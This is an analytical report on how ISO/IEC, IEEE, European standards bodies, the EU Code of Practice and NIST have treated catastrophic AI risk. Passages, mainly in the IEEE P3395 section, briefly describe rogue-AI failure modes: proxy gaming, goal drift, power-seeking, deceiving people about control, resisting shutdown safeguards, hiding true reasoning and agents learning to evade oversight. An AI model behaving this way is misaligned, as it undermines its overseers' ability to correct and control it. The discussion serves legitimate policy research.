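Roberts and Ziosi use this point to defend the traditional bodies. Governments already rely on ISO and IEC when they write regulations, and auditors certify companies against their standards. This can create the outside pressure that a consortium lacks. A developer may face no consequences for ignoring an MLCommons benchmark, but it would have a reason to use the benchmark if a regulator required compliance with an ISO standard that referred to it.

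This is a good answer to people who want to replace ISO, but a less convincing defence of Roberts and Ziosi's own division of labour, because the faster institutions would still make the difficult decisions. Suppose an ISO standard requires developers to use a recognised test for biological misuse, and an industry consortium then writes a very easy one. An auditor could confirm that every developer had passed, and the certificate would make the weak test look more respectable. Government safety institutes would have less reason to be lenient with the companies, so their poor connection to SC 42 is a gap in the plan.

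Interviewees said that few companies used international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as a partial exception, and that many felt overwhelmed by the number of competing standards. They also worried that a certificate for a language model could soon lose its value because the developer keeps changing the model. Some thought it would make more sense to certify the organisation instead.

### Applying the argument to catastrophic risk

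Roberts and Ziosi studied only fairness, so applying their conclusion to catastrophic risk is an inference, and it works much better for some tasks than for others.

It works well for detailed tests of dangerous capabilities, which change quickly and which few people know how to write. These tests may also need to stay secret, since a thorough test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could itself contain dangerous information. It would be hard to keep them secret in a committee with 800 experts from 49 countries.

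The case for leaving general duties to others is much weaker. Roberts and Ziosi want traditional bodies to write standards for processes and management, which could include a requirement to assess catastrophic risk before releasing a frontier model. But they also say these bodies should not "target specific emergent risks". That might rule out a clause that named biological weapons but allow one that required developers to consider mass casualties in general. Roberts and Ziosi don't say where the line falls, and they had no reason to draw it when considering fairness.

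Waiting for evidence is also more dangerous with catastrophic risk than with near-term harms. A committee can let researchers and courts learn from biased hiring tools, then write down what works. Some people suffer in the meantime, but the mistakes are usually limited and often reversible. If a committee waits for a similar record of failures before it treats catastrophic risk as well established, the standard may arrive after the event it was supposed to prevent. Near misses and laboratory tests could provide some of the evidence earlier, but the committee would have to decide to accept them.

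SC 42's planning suggests that its members expected to wait years before working on AGI. Its subgroups draw up road maps every year, and the September 2025 business plan from ISO/IEC JTC 1 includes extracts. The group on computational approaches listed a "potential AGI related topic" for five or more years ahead, while its nearer plans included more efficient training and smaller models. The entry doesn't mention safety, and the plan gives no reason for the delay. The plan lists consumers and developing countries among the outside groups that SC 42's leaders had been trying to attract, but not frontier developers or safety researchers.

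## IEEE P3395, a project that names rogue AI

IEEE's best-known AI standards are the 7000 series, which grew out of the initiative behind *Ethically Aligned Design*. By autumn 2026, its main published documents were:

| Subject | Standard | Year |
|---|---|---|
| A process for dealing with ethical concerns during design | 7000 | 2021 |
| Transparency of autonomous systems | 7001 | 2021 |
| Data privacy | 7002 | 2022 |
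| Algorithmic bias | 7003 | 2024 |
| Employers' handling of staff data | 7005 | 2021 |
| Shared concepts for ethical robotics | 7007 | 2021 |
| Fail-safe design | 7009 | 2024 |
| Effects on human well-being | 7010 | 2020 |
| Systems that imitate empathy | 7014 and 7014.1 | 2024 and 2026 |
| AI literacy | 7015 | 2026 |

Outsiders tend to see this series as typical of IEEE's work on AI. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024), for example, gives a sample of seven IEEE projects on AI assurance, all from this series.

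The standard closest to catastrophic risk is 7009, which covers how to measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. For example, a delivery robot that loses its cameras should stop at the kerb instead of driving on. This helps with loss of control caused by a malfunction. But in 2016, IEEE's superintelligence committee was worried about a system that works well and has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. A power cut-off on separate hardware might stop either system. Testing the cut-off would be less convincing for a system with a reason to resist it, because fail-safe testing normally assumes that the system isn't trying to get around the safeguard.

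Even projects on popular subjects took a long time. The bias project was under way by the end of 2017, but its standard is dated 2024. According to minutes from IEEE (2022), too few members attended the group's 9 June 2022 meeting to approve the agenda. Slow progress on a volunteer project is therefore weak evidence that its subject is unwelcome.

### Four risks and their likely source

On 21 September 2023, IEEE authorised project P3395 (the "P" marks an unfinished project). *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques* gives four examples of the risks in its scope: "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's". The standard would define terms and set out a strategy for reducing risks from the behaviour of AI models.

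Three months earlier, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) had divided the subject into four categories with the same names, in the same order. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

| Category | What goes wrong | Some suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause widespread harm, for example with an engineered pathogen | Restrict access to the most dangerous models, make developers legally liable |
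| AI race | Competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | A developer has a serious accident, or somebody steals its model | Audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | People lose control of systems more intelligent than they are | Research into keeping AI controllable |

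IEEE almost certainly got its list from this overview, directly or indirectly, but there is no documented link. IEEE's project page gives no source. *AI Horizon Scanning* (Tambouratzis, Cortês and Liddle, 2024) and *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (Tong, Cortês and colleagues, 2025), two later papers by members of the working group, don't cite the overview. It is also unclear who wrote the scope, and that person may have known the literature on catastrophic risk much better than the people who later did the work.

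The four categories would be hard to fit into one standard about how models behave. Misuse suits it best, since a standard can require a model to refuse certain requests. Organisational risks would suit a management-system standard better. An AI race is a problem between companies or countries, which a voluntary standard can do little about. As for rogue AIs, Hendrycks and colleagues mostly suggested research, because nobody yet had a reliable method to standardise. They described four ways that control might fail:

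- a system pursues a flawed measure of what people want to an extreme (proxy gaming)
- its goals change as it adapts to new circumstances
- it seeks power because power helps with its goals
- it deceives people into thinking they are in control

A committee could have asked developers to test for each of these and report the results, even without a cure for any of them.

### What the working group wrote

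The group held its first meeting in early November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its members said the order gave them important impetus. But it can't explain why IEEE authorised the project, because IEEE did so more than five weeks before Biden signed the order.

The group's first white paper, also called *AI Horizon Scanning* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024), has ten authors. Marina Cortês, who chairs the group, and Andrew Liddle are cosmologists. The others include two cybersecurity specialists, a software engineer, a language-processing researcher, an industrial maintenance expert, a professor with a doctorate in educational psychology, and an entrepreneur who also writes travel stories. None of their biographies mentions a job at a frontier developer or an AI safety organisation. Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah, who had chaired the superintelligence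 committee, are not among the authors.

The paper covers misinformation, privacy, accountability and AI's use of electricity, but its main concern is cascade failure, in which a fault in one system spreads to others that depend on it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, which people had to restart one by one. AI did not cause this, but Cortês and colleagues worried that essential services could come to depend on a few AI components, much as they already depend on a few cloud providers. A single fault could then disrupt food, transport and banking at the same time.

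The group wanted critical infrastructure to have no single point of failure, and wanted operators to test automatic updates before rolling them out. An auditor could check both, so they would be easier to turn into requirements than anything about rogue AI. They also bear on catastrophic risk, since a long enough breakdown in food or water supplies could kill many people. The group had thus kept a part of catastrophic risk that the four categories in the scope barely mention.

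Cortês and colleagues wrote that they "see no threat to human existence" from AGI, and that the working group's standard would not deal with risk from AGI in any form. This excludes nearly everything Hendrycks and colleagues meant by rogue AIs, which they had defined as systems more intelligent than people. IEEE's page still lists rogue AIs in the project's scope.

The white paper carries a disclaimer that it represents only its authors' views, and other members may have disagreed. But the chair, vice-chair and secretary are among the authors, so the paper carries more weight than an individual member's opinion.

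They gave several reasons for leaving AGI out. Some of the physicists among them had argued elsewhere that it posed no immediate risk. They thought that talk of an apocalypse could distract people from the dangers of existing systems, or make them feel that nothing would help. They compared predictions of AI doom to the 1930s fear that radio would end democracy. They also cited the organisers of a prize for AGI research, who had claimed, wrongly as it now appears, that progress towards AGI had stalled.

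The worry about distraction is reasonable for a small group of volunteers with limited time, but the other reasons don't justify excluding the subject. An IEEE standard can stay active for ten years without revision, so a risk doesn't have to be immediate to belong in one. The radio comparison shows that frightening predictions are sometimes wrong, but engineers routinely plan for accidents they think are unlikely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had criticised common arguments against AGI arriving soon, and Cortês and colleagues replied that weak arguments against something don't make it true. That is correct, but it isn't enough for a committee to rule out a danger.

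Cortês and colleagues were more rigorous about biological weapons. In January 2024, OpenAI reported that its models were at most mildly useful for creating a biological threat. They objected that OpenAI's study was too small to rule out a real effect, and added that a company that fears a bad result has an incentive to run tests too insensitive to find one. A standard could have addressed this, for instance by setting a minimum sample size or requiring outside testers, but they did not propose that.

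Tambouratzis and colleagues surveyed recent technology in a later part of the series, including a good deal on chip makers, share prices and nuclear power. They briefly raised the possibility that models could become too complex and powerful for people to guide. They also warned that the reasoning a model shows its user may differ from the reasoning it actually used, which could make it harder to catch a deceptive system by reading its explanations. They proposed no safeguard against either problem. The group planned other papers on regulation, health and mental health, but none on rogue AI.

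### P3396 and the focus on outcomes

IEEE authorised P3396 on the same day as P3395. P3396 is a recommended practice for defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility. IEEE says it covers the whole life of an AI system while "preserving the benefits of innovation".

Richard Tong, who chairs the IEEE AI standards committee that oversees both projects, explains the thinking behind it with co-authors including Cortês and Janusz Zalewski, the secretary of the P3395 group. They distinguish process risks, which come from how people build or run a system, from outcome risks, which come from what the system produces and does. Biased training data is a process risk, and harm to a patient from bad medical advice is an outcome risk. They argue that outcomes should come first for generative AI, since a perfectly transparent model can still produce something harmful.

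They then sort a system's outputs into four types, each with its own main concern:

- Images, sound and other content that people take as direct observation can deceive them.
- Statements of fact can be wrong, so the main measure is accuracy.
- Advice, decisions and plans can be unsafe or unfair.
- Passwords, keys and commands can open or operate other systems, so the main concerns are security and privacy.

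Starting from outcomes could catch harms that an orderly management process misses, but this approach is harder to apply to disasters that have never happened. For those, an assessor must rely largely on evidence about the process, such as how well the developer tested the model and protected its weights.

The four types are also an awkward fit for some dangerous outputs. Suppose a model gives correct instructions for growing a lethal pathogen. The answer does well as a statement of fact, because the framework measures accuracy for that type. To catch the danger, an assessor would have to treat the answer as a plan, where Tong and colleagues want developers to block clearly dangerous recommendations. They allow one output to belong to several types, so a careful assessor would catch the danger, but a careless one might miss it.

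Loss of control fits the framework even less well. Tong and colleagues deliberately treat AI as a tool and identify a responsible person at every step, whether developer, deployer or user. This is a good way to stop companies from blaming their software. But the framework covers what can go wrong when someone uses an output, and a system out of human control may act without anyone choosing to use what it produces. Tong and colleagues come closest to this problem in their advice on commands, where they say deployers should run AI-written code in a sealed environment and review the system's actions before they affect anything real. That would make it harder for a system to escape, although they present it as ordinary security. They leave open whether autonomous agents will need new categories.

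### Still active in late 2026

Three years after IEEE authorised P3395, there was no public sign of a draft or a ballot. IEEE groups often circulate drafts privately, so one may exist. The project does not appear among the finished, modified or withdrawn projects in IEEE's February 2026 approvals, those of March, those of May and June or the list that runs to 17 September. IEEE's page still describes it as active. (The white papers sometimes misprint its number as P3995, which now belongs to a project on central bank digital currencies.)

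The page gives no expiry date for P3395's authorisation, but the usual four-year term would run until at least September 2027. The deadline is probably 31 December 2027, since IEEE usually ends authorisations on the last day of a year. The board could extend it. In September 2025, IEEE (2025) considered extending its AI literacy project to the end of 2026, and that project's standard was approved before that date.

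P3396 has not moved quickly either. AI Standards Hub's *Recommended Practice for Defining and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk, Safety, Trustworthiness*, an entry in a British database, still listed it at the pre-draft stage in June 2025. P3396 seems to have more support from the parent committee than P3395 does. IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* page lists P3396 among seven leading standards and projects but omits P3395. This is only a hint, because the page is partly out of date and still describes an AI governance standard as a project, though IEEE approved it in spring 2026.

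### Opening a project and finishing it

In 2023, IEEE's rules let a few volunteers start work on rogue AI with the backing of one committee and the board. Well before any ballot, the group's leaders decided that rogue AI wasn't a real danger, and it lost its place in the project. That supports the explanation based on committee membership more than the one based on consensus procedure. The group wrote most confidently about infrastructure and security, which several of its members knew well.

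A draft on rogue AI would also need voters to approve it and companies to use it. The parent committee's published list of needs gives little sign of demand, since it is mostly about governance, shared terminology and making systems work together. The same committee has opened narrower projects with more obvious users. IEEE's *Standard for Risk Management Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* covers risks organisations face when developing or using generative AI. Another project covers safeguards in generative models against child sexual abuse, which shows that IEEE's volunteers will take on serious misuse when the harm is specific and already happening.

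A different IEEE committee took the opposite approach in February 2026, when it started a project on chatbot safety. The scope of IEEE's *Standard for Safety, Reliability, and Explainable Deployment of User-Facing Conversational Artificial Intelligence* includes crisis support for users and predictable behaviour, but excludes users who want to commit crimes such as cyberattacks or making weapons. The committee may have excluded them simply to keep the project small enough to finish, but a chatbot could therefore meet the future standard while giving substantial help to a terrorist.

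Specialists from frontier developers have worked on standards elsewhere. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes how to protect AI systems against the most capable attackers, including states. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former CISO of Google DeepMind. Security engineers from the labs helped develop and stress-test the controls, so the people who would have to apply them had a say in whether they were workable. The task force cautions that the people it thanks do not necessarily endorse the whole document. It had the expertise and likely users that P3395 lacked, but it had not held a formal ballot on its text, as IEEE does.

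## Europe's split between product standards and a code for the largest models

A few volunteers and a willing committee were enough to start P3395. In the European Union, lawmakers largely decided which AI risks the standards bodies would work on, and they assigned the most extreme ones elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models on which many systems run. A high-risk system is one whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Its provider has to manage risks, check data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The Act also puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than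 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

One product can fall under both sets of rules. If a company sells a recruitment agent built on another firm's frontier model, the seller is responsible for the agent and the developer for the model, as Nannini and colleagues explain.

Harmonised standards were meant to support the rules on high-risk systems. For the largest models, the Act relied first on a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet their legal duties.

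### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. Two months later CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The Commission sent the two bodies a standardisation request in May 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. They agreed on its content only in December 2023.

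So the original request could hardly have covered systemic risk. The Commission had another chance to include it in June 2025, when it replaced the request to match the final law, but it deliberately left the scope of the standards unchanged in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new request covers ten subjects, all for high-risk systems: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules).

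Its detailed instructions also suit ordinary products better than frontier models. The standards must reduce risks that arise from a system's design, given its intended purpose. Unlike a tool for ranking CVs, a general-purpose model has no obvious purpose, and someone who uses one to design a pathogen is doing something its developer never intended. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse, but misuse of a CV-ranking tool is unlikely to cause mass deaths.

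The Commission also asked for standards that reflect the "state of the art", meaning accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. Tests for whether a model deceives its developers would probably not have qualified in 2023.

The request still covers some catastrophic risk. AI that controls critical infrastructure counts as high-risk, so a good robustness standard could help prevent a deadly failure in a water or electricity network. Nannini and colleagues also discuss the danger that an AI agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) will learn to evade human oversight, which is close to loss of control. They report that The Future Society, a non-profit, expected the standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

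### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

European standards bodies often adopt international standards whole. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards came directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's from IEC, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying. For the AI Act, the Commission allowed this only where an international standard matched the law's definitions and aims.

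The European Commission objected to the idea of risk in ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that had looked like the natural choice for quality management. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that ISO understood risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act meant risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission later ruled 42001 unsuitable for the Act's article on quality management, as it told the European Ombudsman in February 2026.

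If a hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants, the ISO definition of risk lets the company weigh the harm to them against the sales it would lose by fixing the tool. The Commission's request defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as medical-device standards do, so the harm counts even if the company loses no money. The Commission's description of ISO/IEC 42001 is slightly unfair, because the standard does require an assessment of effects on people.

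Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, gave Corporate Europe Observatory a different reason, saying that ISO/IEC 42001 is about an organisation and its processes while the Act is about products.

The dispute over 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that American and large technology companies had pushed hard to use the international standard. The committee eventually agreed to go through it line by line and keep what fitted the Act. Some interviewees suspected, without offering proof, that the companies wanted the delay.

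The same expert said nobody in SC 42 had challenged the ISO definition of risk until the Act made the difference matter. Many people sat on both committees, so new members alone can't explain why the argument began. This is good evidence for the institutional-incentives explanation, because a legal deadline led experts to confront a problem they had tolerated for years.

The evidence here for the consensus-procedure explanation is weaker. The expert also claimed that industry lobbying had often kept ISO/IEC standards as recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. The explanation predicts this kind of softening, but the claim comes from one anonymous person and isn't tied to a particular document.

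The European definition would suit catastrophic risk rather well, but JTC 21 had no request to apply it to the largest models.

### EN 18286 and the new legal deadlines

When the Commission renewed its request in June 2025, it gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August, about ten weeks, to finish standards on all ten subjects. They missed the deadline by a wide margin. Commission officials had reviewed every draft in February and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

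The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was the furthest along. Its draft went out for public enquiry, a period of open comment, on 30 October 2025, and the final vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls EN 18286 the first published standard in support of the Act and says it "changes everything". The standard does change a good deal for companies selling high-risk AI, because it turns a short legal article into requirements on governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. It doesn't cover what a frontier developer should do about dangerous capabilities.

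Six other main drafts, including those on risk management, cybersecurity and bias, had not reached public enquiry by early 2026. CEN and CENELEC planned to publish the most delayed drafts straight after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual final vote, and hoped to finish by the end of the year. The Commission told the Ombudsman it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late and partly because countries were slow to set up supervisory authorities.

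| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Europe's rules on catastrophic risk, which apply to frontier developers, therefore took effect more than two years before the rules for companies selling hiring software, even though the standards committee was working on near-term harms.

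### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the committee's secretariat for a list, it got no reply. Its researchers found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for mentions of JTC 21, then adding others whom colleagues had described as members and a few from conference pages and similar sources.

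| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, and Amazon had two. The investigation names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, which matches what Roberts and Ziosi heard about SC 42.

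The count may overrepresent consultants, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason than a civil servant to advertise the role on LinkedIn, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect some members to be more open than others. The list was also incomplete, since the Commission said more than 200 experts had registered. With 200 members, the combined share of corporations and consultancies, 55% in the count, could be as low as 39% if everyone missing came from outside business, or as high as 68% if everyone missing came from business.

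The Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's membership. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still made up the majority, and defended this by saying that the standards are highly technical. In February 2026 it cited a questionnaire from the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, but the way experts were categorised could also explain the difference, because a self-employed consultant may count as independent in one survey and as business in another. The questionnaire's results are on a closed platform, and the Commission didn't give the number of replies.

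CEN and CENELEC's reply, attached to the Commission's, is mostly about openness. Their rules keep working documents inside the organisations, but anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI, with a website, a newsletter and a LinkedIn group.

The number of participants may matter less than their time and experience. An official from one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert described seven people from different countries who raised their hands to make very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. This account is anonymous, like those of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, but it describes the influence more directly. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national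 delegations. The head of a delegation has to present the position its mirror committee agreed, but can influence how that committee reaches it.

Other groups have some power. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. Neither can vote on the finished standards, because only national bodies vote.

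Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

This evidence supports the claim that large companies have too much influence over rules on fundamental rights, but it has little bearing on catastrophic risk. The civil society groups the Commission mentions represent consumers, trade unions, children and equality bodies, among others. Giving them more seats would probably have led to stronger standards on bias and oversight rather than a standard on engineered pathogens.

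### How experts wrote the Code

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting of the Code of Practice. It appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter. The three chairs in this group were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Marta Ziosi, co-author of the interview study on standards, was a vice-chair.

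Work on the Code began at the end of September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. They simplified the text as they revised it, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mainly made the structure clearer.

Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals signed up to take part. They could comment on drafts but didn't vote on them, so the chairs could keep a passage that many participants disliked. Developers of general-purpose models also met the chairs in separate workshops that other participants did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory criticised this arrangement early on, and later argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* that large companies had used their access to weaken the rules.

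| | EN 18286 | The Code's safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Commission's request, May 2023 | Opening meeting, September 2024 |
| Finish | July 2026 | July 2025 |
| Time taken | About 38 months | Just over 9 months |
| Writers | Experts who joined through national bodies | Nine experts chosen by the AI Office |
| Wider participation | More than 200 experts in JTC 21, then a public enquiry | Nearly 1,000 participants |
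| Decision on the text | Vote of national bodies | Chairs and vice-chairs |
| Legal benefit | Presumption of compliance | Accepted way to show compliance, without the presumption |

The comparison is slightly unfair to JTC 21. The committee started before the law was final, was delayed a year by the dispute over 42001, and had to write requirements that an auditor could check. The chairs of the Code could borrow from frontier safety frameworks that several developers had already published. Even without the delay, EN 18286 would have taken more than two years.

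### The risks it names and the companies that signed

Under the safety and security chapter, a developer has to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The developer also has to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The first draft put large-scale discrimination on the main list, but in the final text it falls under this wider search.

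For each of the four risks, the developer defines levels of risk in advance, mainly by what the model can do, and decides which levels are acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before releasing the model. The developer also decides what is acceptable under ISO/IEC 23894, but the code requires it to assess all four risks.

Roughly two dozen companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the early signatories, although Chinese companies take part in SC 42 and IEEE. Most of the frontier developers that had stayed away from standards committees thus accepted a text about catastrophic risk once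 they had a legal reason to.

A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Commitment 8: who is responsible for the risk

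The chapter's ten commitments are detailed. The eighth, for example, covers responsibility inside the company and has three measures, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses.

Measure 8.1 requires the developer to assign four kinds of responsibility and describe them in its safety and security framework:

- *Risk oversight* means supervising how the company handles systemic risk, typically through a committee of the board.
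- *Risk ownership* means managing the risk itself. The heads of research or of a product might do this.
- *Risk support and monitoring* means helping the owners and checking their work, for example through a chief risk officer.
- *Risk assurance* means giving the board an independent view of whether the whole arrangement works, for example through internal audit.

Suppose a head of product wants to release a model that did worryingly well on a test of biological knowledge. This person owns the risk and has to manage it, but also has a launch date to meet. The risk officer can challenge the test or the safeguards, the auditor can check whether the company followed its own rules, and the board committee hears from all three. If the head of product held all four responsibilities, nobody would be in a position to object.

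Under Measure 8.2, the developer must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. A safety team can't test a large model without computing power. Measure 8.3 requires the developer to promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff take a balanced approach to risk and can raise concerns.

The Commission notes in its analysis that all three measures in Commitment 8 reflect practice in other safety-critical industries. That counts against the view that catastrophic risk was too immature a subject for standards bodies. Banks and other companies had divided responsibility for risk in much this way for years, and ISO and IEC have long experience of writing management standards. JTC 21 or SC 42 could have written most of the commitment without settling any open questions about how AI models behave.

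However, writing the Code quickly left ambiguities in it. More than a year after the Code appeared, the analysis still found that Measure 8.1 needed clarification, and offered developers a detailed checklist. A standards committee might have argued over those ambiguities before publication.

### A request before any vote

The ten subjects in the Commission's request came from the articles on high-risk systems, and JTC 21's experts spent their time on those. Because nobody had asked for a standard on loss of control, the committee's ballot record would not show national bodies rejecting one.

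A committee like JTC 21 can also start work that the Commission hasn't requested, so a national body could have proposed a voluntary standard on frontier models. But the committee was already years late with work that thousands of companies needed, so even a good proposal for additional work would have been unlikely to succeed.

The contrast with the Code doesn't establish which of the three explanations is right, because the Code's drafting differed from standards work in mandate, membership and procedure. The drafters were asked to write about systemic risk, included specialists in it, and didn't need a vote.

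However, lawmakers had named the main dangers before the AI Office chose any chairs. The introductory text of the AI Act mentions biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves and problems of human control. The AI Office presumably looked for people who understood those dangers because the law required a document about them. This makes institutional incentives the best explanation for the European case, with membership following from the mandate. The effect of consensus procedure is harder to judge, since JTC 21 never had to vote on the subject.

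The case also gives some support to the view that it was reasonable to leave catastrophic risk to another institution. Europe did roughly what Roberts and Ziosi recommend, using a slow committee for established problems and a faster group for new ones. Developers had a usable code by the summer of 2025, a year before JTC 21 finished its first standard. If the Commission had also sent systemic risk to JTC 21, frontier developers might still be waiting for one.

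### Will the Code become a standard?

The AI Act treats the Code as an interim tool. The Act also provides for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, and a developer that followed one would gain a presumption of compliance, which the Code can't offer. The 2026 amendments made this difference more important by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal decision.

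The Commission has not set a date for AI model standards. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying the start of work on them so that it can test the Code first. The current request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027 and covers only high-risk systems, so the Commission would have to extend it or issue a new one.

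There are good reasons to wait, since developers have used the Code for little more than a year and tests for frontier models are still changing quickly. But the process is slow. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the standard in about March 2030. They could probably finish sooner by starting with the parts least likely to change, such as Commitment 8, and leaving the tests for dangerous capabilities in a code that experts can revise.

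## The United States: NIST's voluntary framework and its testing centre

The United States had no federal law like the AI Act for standards committees to support. Most federal technical guidance on AI has come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that safety researchers lobbied in 2019. NIST is a measurement institute within the Department of Commerce whose laboratories calibrate instruments, sell reference materials and develop test methods. It isn't a regulator, and companies are free to ignore its AI guidance.

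NIST also has no vote in ISO, where ANSI, a private non-profit, represents the United States. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* quotes NIST describing the country's approach to standards as led by the private sector. NIST staff can sit on the American mirror committee, but so can employees of any company. NIST therefore influences standards mainly by writing material that committees want to borrow.

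NIST publishes drafts of its own guidance, invites comments and then decides on the final text without a ballot. If voting was the reason other bodies' documents left out catastrophic risk, NIST should have written much more about it.

### The 2023 framework

Congress ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in a law that took effect at the start of 2021. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after about 18 months of work and some 400 sets of formal comments. It is for organisations of any size that design, sell or use AI, and it lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

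- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The rest of the framework describes four functions. Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will get worse overnight. The hospital first decides who is responsible for the software's risks (govern). It then works out where staff will use the predictions and whom a mistake could hurt (map), tests the software for errors and bias (measure), and decides whether to use it and with what precautions (manage). ISO/IEC 23894, published a few days later, describes a similar process.

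Most of the seven characteristics are near-term concerns, but the framework deals with extreme harm more directly than the ISO/IEC standards do. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Its examples of harm include damage to the global financial system and to the planet. Under the framework, organisations should safely stop developing and deploying a system if catastrophic risks are present, and resume only once they can sufficiently manage those risks. Neither ISO/IEC 23894 nor 42001 has an equally plain instruction to stop.

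But that is one sentence in a document of about forty pages. NIST did not define a catastrophic risk, give an example or suggest a test for one. The framework also lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so a developer that doesn't believe its model could cause a catastrophe has no reason to think the sentence applies to it.

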